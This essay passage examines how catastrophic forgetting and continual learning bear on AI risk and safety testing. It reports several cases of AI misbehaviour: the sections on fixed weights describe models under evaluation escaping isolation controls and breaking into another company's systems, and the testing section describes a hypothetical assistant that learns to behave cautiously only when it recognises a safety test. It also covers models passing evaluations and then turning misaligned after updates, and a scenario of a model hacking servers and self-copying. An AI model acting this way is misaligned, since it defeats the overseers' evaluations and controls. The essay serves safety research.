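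Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, divides the whole network into parts that change at different speeds. According to IBM, some components change quickly and handle the immediate context, slower ones capture more stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. Google's prototype, Hope, is based on Titans. It had lower perplexity than a standard transformer and several recurrent networks, meaning it was less uncertain about the next token. Hope also scored higher on tests of common-sense reasoning, and it beat the rival designs Mamba 2 and TTT at finding a single fact hidden in a long text.

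These tests measure how well a model predicts text, reasons and uses a long input. None of them tests whether a system that does a job for six months gets better at it and keeps its other skills. Goodhart said the results do not resolve forgetting, although they suggest that spreading updates over several timescales can reduce interference.

### The prediction for 2026

Public evidence up to early October 2026 suggests that Douglas's prediction had not yet come true, though it had almost three months left. In August, Patel still discussed continual learning as a future development and listed what would change once it worked. In her talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Stephanie Chan also described widely deployed agents that learn continually as a prospect whose consequences researchers should think about.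 She presented results on whether in-context learning can help direct weight updates to the right place by identifying the current task more accurately.

In late September, Kumari described commercial assistants as remembering users by putting stored information back into the context. Some companies want to go further. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the founders of a start-up called Engram say they want to train a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that it knows a company as well as someone who has worked there for several years. Their stated aim is not evidence that customers are using such a model.

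Douglas did not define what would count as a satisfying solution, and a company could be updating a deployed model's weights without announcing it. Lambert would accept a system that improves through notes and longer contexts as a solution, and by his standard the year has brought some progress. Patel would accept such a system only if an AI editor hired in January understood his channel by July as well as a person would.

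## What forgetting implies for AI risk

Continual learning "largely doesn't exist yet" in language models, according to *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. It can therefore still be tempting to take the last step of the 2010s argument, from the limits of neural networks to reassurance about AI. That step can rest on either of two independent inferences. One is that a system that cannot accumulate skills stays narrow and is therefore harmless. The other is that a model that learns nothing lasting after its release cannot be dangerous.

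### Can a system that forgets become broad?

A system that could not accumulate skills by any method would stay narrow. But the experiments on forgetting showed only that networks lose old skills when trained on tasks one after another, and developers built broadly skilled models by training them on many tasks together instead. Later fine-tuning makes a language model lose some of those skills, but it can still do more than the task it was last trained on.

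The inference from forgetting to narrowness therefore fails for any skill on which developers can collect data in advance. It keeps some force for knowledge that exists only in one workplace, and for fields that nobody has invented yet. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from the same LessWrong series, quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes on the second of these. Since about 30,000 BC, people have invented new fields and built further fields on them. Byrnes believes that language models cannot do this, and that if they can, it would at least require updating the weights, because centuries of new knowledge would not fit in a context window. Even on this view, a model could be broadly competent in existing fields.

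Training can also broaden a model's skills in ways nobody planned. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 preprint by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, cites a finding that adding computer code to a model's pretraining data improved its reasoning in ordinary language.

A narrow system could still do great damage, for example a program that did nothing except break into other computers. Etzioni's claim was about AI taking over, which probably requires many skills, so narrowness is a better reason to doubt a takeover than to doubt serious harm.

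### How much time the missing ability buys

A more modest reassurance is that forgetting may delay powerful AI. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) wrote that the lack of continual learning made him doubt that AI would transform the economy in the next few years. A delay could also make further delay more likely. The computing power used to train leading systems had been growing more than fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years, and Patel thinks this cannot continue past 2030. Progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms, and he expects the chance of general AI arriving in any one year to fall sharply.

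His estimates were very wide, and he still thought it made sense to prepare for a superintelligence with the wrong goals as early as 2028. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* expresses less confidence in any delay and cites recent research as a sign that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume.

The delay might also end early if AI systems did the missing research themselves. Companies could use today's laborious training methods to build an AI researcher, run a million copies of it, and have them work out how to learn from experience. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel called this "super implausible" because the researcher would lack learning abilities that children have. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a researcher can discover how an ability works without having it, just as people who could not multiply large numbers in their heads designed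 calculators.

The lack of continual learning probably delays an AI that can take over any job, but it gives much less assurance about systems that are already good at one dangerous thing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Transformer, thinks that models stuck near their current level without continual learning could still have "a transformational impact". Patel's ceiling of a quarter of white-collar employment also leaves room for a good deal of disruption.

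### What fixed weights guarantee

The predictability of frozen weights, which Goodhart stressed to IBM, is an advantage for safety. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026), by Fazl Barez, explains that safety testers evaluate the same model the public then uses, so their report stays valid until the developer issues a new version.

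*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, a self-described outsider's entry for an essay prize on the future of AI, argues that freezing a network's weights rules out an AI takeover. The essay says a frozen network forms no new memories, so it cannot keep track of which steps of a plan it has completed and "cannot form a strategy to keep you from turning it off".

Even without lasting learning, an agent can use its context or written notes to keep track of which steps it has completed. In July 2026, before anyone had publicly solved continual learning, models under evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into another company's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One such case is enough to refute the claim that a system needs lasting learning before it can do unauthorised harm in several steps.

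Fixed weights do not even guarantee fixed behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system's answer y to an input x as a draw from a probability distribution

p(y | z, x)

where z is the system's internal state. The state includes the weights, but also the current context and any stored notes. If nothing in z ever changes, a test result for one user holds for all of them. An assistant with a memory feature has fixed weights and a changing z, so the same question can get a different answer in March than in January. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that current models can lose some of their safety behaviour even within a session.

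Fixed weights do make it easier to undo harmful learning. If an assistant picks up something harmful from a document or a note, the developer can delete that text and recover the model that the testers saw. Barez points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern once it is in the weights. The developer could restore a saved copy of the old weights, but that would also erase everything useful the model had learned since.

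Models' weights also change between tests, because developers update models without renaming them and businesses fine-tune them for their own use. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are harmless.

An outsider may find such a change hard to detect. Language models vary their answers between attempts, and the AI judges that score them make mistakes, so two tests of an unchanged model can disagree. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring this noise first and counting only larger differences as drift. The researchers tried the method on models they had deliberately altered by known amounts, and it correctly found no difference between two samples from the same model.

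*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that black-box tests, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs, cannot separate models that will stay safe after an update from models that will not. A toy model with output a·b·x, where a and b are weights, shows how this is possible. A version with a = 1 and b = 1 and a version with a = 10 and b = 0.1 both output exactly x for every input, so no black-box test can tell them apart.

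We now train each version for one step on one example, where an input of 1 should give 1.1, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is proportional to the other weight. In the first version, both weights rise to 1.01 and the output becomes 1.02. In the second, the weight a hardly changes but b doubles to 0.2, and the output rises to 2.00.

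*Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows that a language model can pass standard tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to misuse, and then become severely misaligned after one harmless update. The capacity to hide such behaviour grew with model size. The result doesn't show that an ordinary model is likely to behave this way, but it does mean that testers have to repeat their tests after every update.

### Forgetting as a brake

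If forgetting limits AI systems, curing it would make them more capable, which some people have found alarming. Wade's 2017 news report in The Engineer, *DeepMind research brings strong AI one step closer*, called general AI a "holy grail/terrifying existential threat" and described DeepMind's new method, elastic weight consolidation, as a step towards it. According to the report, Kirkpatrick thought such an AI was still a long way off.

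The prize essay's author worries about a machine "that can add to its skill-set without bounds" and names catastrophic forgetting and the difficulty of working out causes and formulas from observations as the two obstacles to building one. Once researchers solve both, a single system could keep adding skills and find connections between them. With the wrong goals, it could be a "monster" even if it had no feelings. The author thought it more likely than not that this would take five to ten years.

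The same author was reassured by a prediction that nobody would bother to build such a machine, because a thousand specialised networks would outperform one general network given the same data and computing power. Several results in earlier sections support part of this, since networks trained on one Atari game usually outscored networks trained on many. But a company that sells one model for many purposes does not need it to be the best at each, and language model developers have mostly chosen to build general models.

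Patel worries that an AI company could combine what all the copies of its model learn, whereas a person who learns a job keeps the skill in one head. If 10,000 copies each spent a year in a different job and their learning went into one set of weights, the resulting model would have 10,000 years of varied experience after one year. Patel thinks such a system might become a superintelligence fairly quickly, even with no further improvement in its algorithms.

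Pooling on that scale would require a very effective way to prevent forgetting, or a way to train on everyone's experience together. Published methods fall far short of that scale, and the longest sequence in the language model experiments described earlier was 11 tasks. Patel also expects some warning, because companies have an incentive to release new abilities quickly and the public would probably see a faulty early version first.

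*AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes continual training inside a fictional company called OpenBrain. In January 2027, OpenBrain trains a model, Agent-2, almost continuously on a growing collection of video games, coding problems and research tasks. Each day the company replaces the model's weights with a newer version, trained on data that the previous day's version produced. Agent-2 triples the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. The safety team then discovers that if the model escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection, although the tests do not show whether it would want to.

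Most of this danger comes from skills that OpenBrain chose to train, and it would remain if the company stopped updating Agent-2. Daily updates make the model improve faster, but they also mean that the safety team's findings soon describe an old version. OpenBrain may not need a cure for forgetting, since it can keep training on old tasks as it adds new ones. The scenario is a forecast told as a story, so it isn't evidence that events will go this way. A November 2025 note explains that when the group published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for general AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

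A model that learned from its work could also acquire new goals. Developers choose post-training material partly to avoid teaching bad habits, but nobody chooses a model's everyday tasks for that purpose. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with people who bill by the hour, who can become less honest about how they spend their time. A model might also reflect on its instructions, settle conflicts between them in a way its developer did not intend, and save the conclusion. If many copies shared one memory, the conclusion could spread to all of them.

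*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats these risks as much worse when a model can drift without limit and stores what it learns in a form people cannot read. Memories written in plain language would give monitors something extra to check, and a model that learned quickly could also learn quickly from corrections. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* found no company risk report, apart from Anthropic's on Claude Mythos, that explicitly discussed misalignment spreading while a particular model was in use.

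### Testing a system that keeps learning

Barez illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then keeps updating its weights from its users' reactions. It talks to security researchers and becomes better at exploiting software flaws. It also learns to give way when users object to a refusal, because most of them have a good reason. If 95 out of every 100 such users are legitimate, rewarding the model for satisfying them teaches it to give way to the other five as well. It may even learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one. The original test results then no longer apply to CodeBot, even though nobody has attacked it.

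A continual learner could forget its safety training just as it could forget its arithmetic, because its habit of refusing harmful requests is stored in the same weights as its other abilities. A remedy for forgetting might therefore make the system safer, but only if it preserved the safety training too. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, would protect refusals only if the old tasks' data included requests that the model should refuse. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* also distinguishes preserving task performance from preserving alignment.

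Repeated testing is the obvious way to check a model that keeps learning, but Barez objects that the model would also learn from the tests and so could learn to pass them. Pacchiardi and colleagues avoid this by switching off learning during each test, but they consider it infeasible to test every user's version of the model after every change.

One proposal is to test how a system could change with use. Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long sequences of sessions with simulated users, some ordinary and some hostile, and pause at intervals to measure abilities and behaviour. They would use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change.

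Such forecasts could fail for the same reason as long-range weather forecasts. If small differences between two copies of a system grow exponentially, a difference of size d becomes about d·e^(λt) after t sessions, where λ is the growth rate. If differences double every session, one of 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten sessions, and measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only 3.3 sessions. A system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour and settle into a bad one only after a rare sequence of inputs. No number of good runs could rule out such a pattern, though a single bad run would prove it exists.

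Nobody yet knows how often real systems behave like this. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers choose learning rules that make small differences shrink, limit how much a system learns before its next test, and stop or reverse the learning when the monitor can no longer track the system. Barez suggests a legal limit on how far a model may drift before it must be retested.

Methods for making models safe face a similar difficulty. In the abstract of *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), Stephanie Chan points out that many of them, including common forms of post-training, assume a single, unchanging base model.

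*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 single out some models by the amount of computing power used to train them. That amount becomes a poor guide to a model's abilities if the model keeps learning from its users, and there could eventually be as many models as users.

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, also asks who would be liable. In his example, a developer makes sure that its model does not discriminate by race, and a software company adapts the model for insurers. Over months of use by an insurance agent, the model learns to discriminate against some clients. The agent's use caused the change, but the agent neither intended it nor knew how to prevent it. The developer knows far more about such risks but no longer controls what the model learns.
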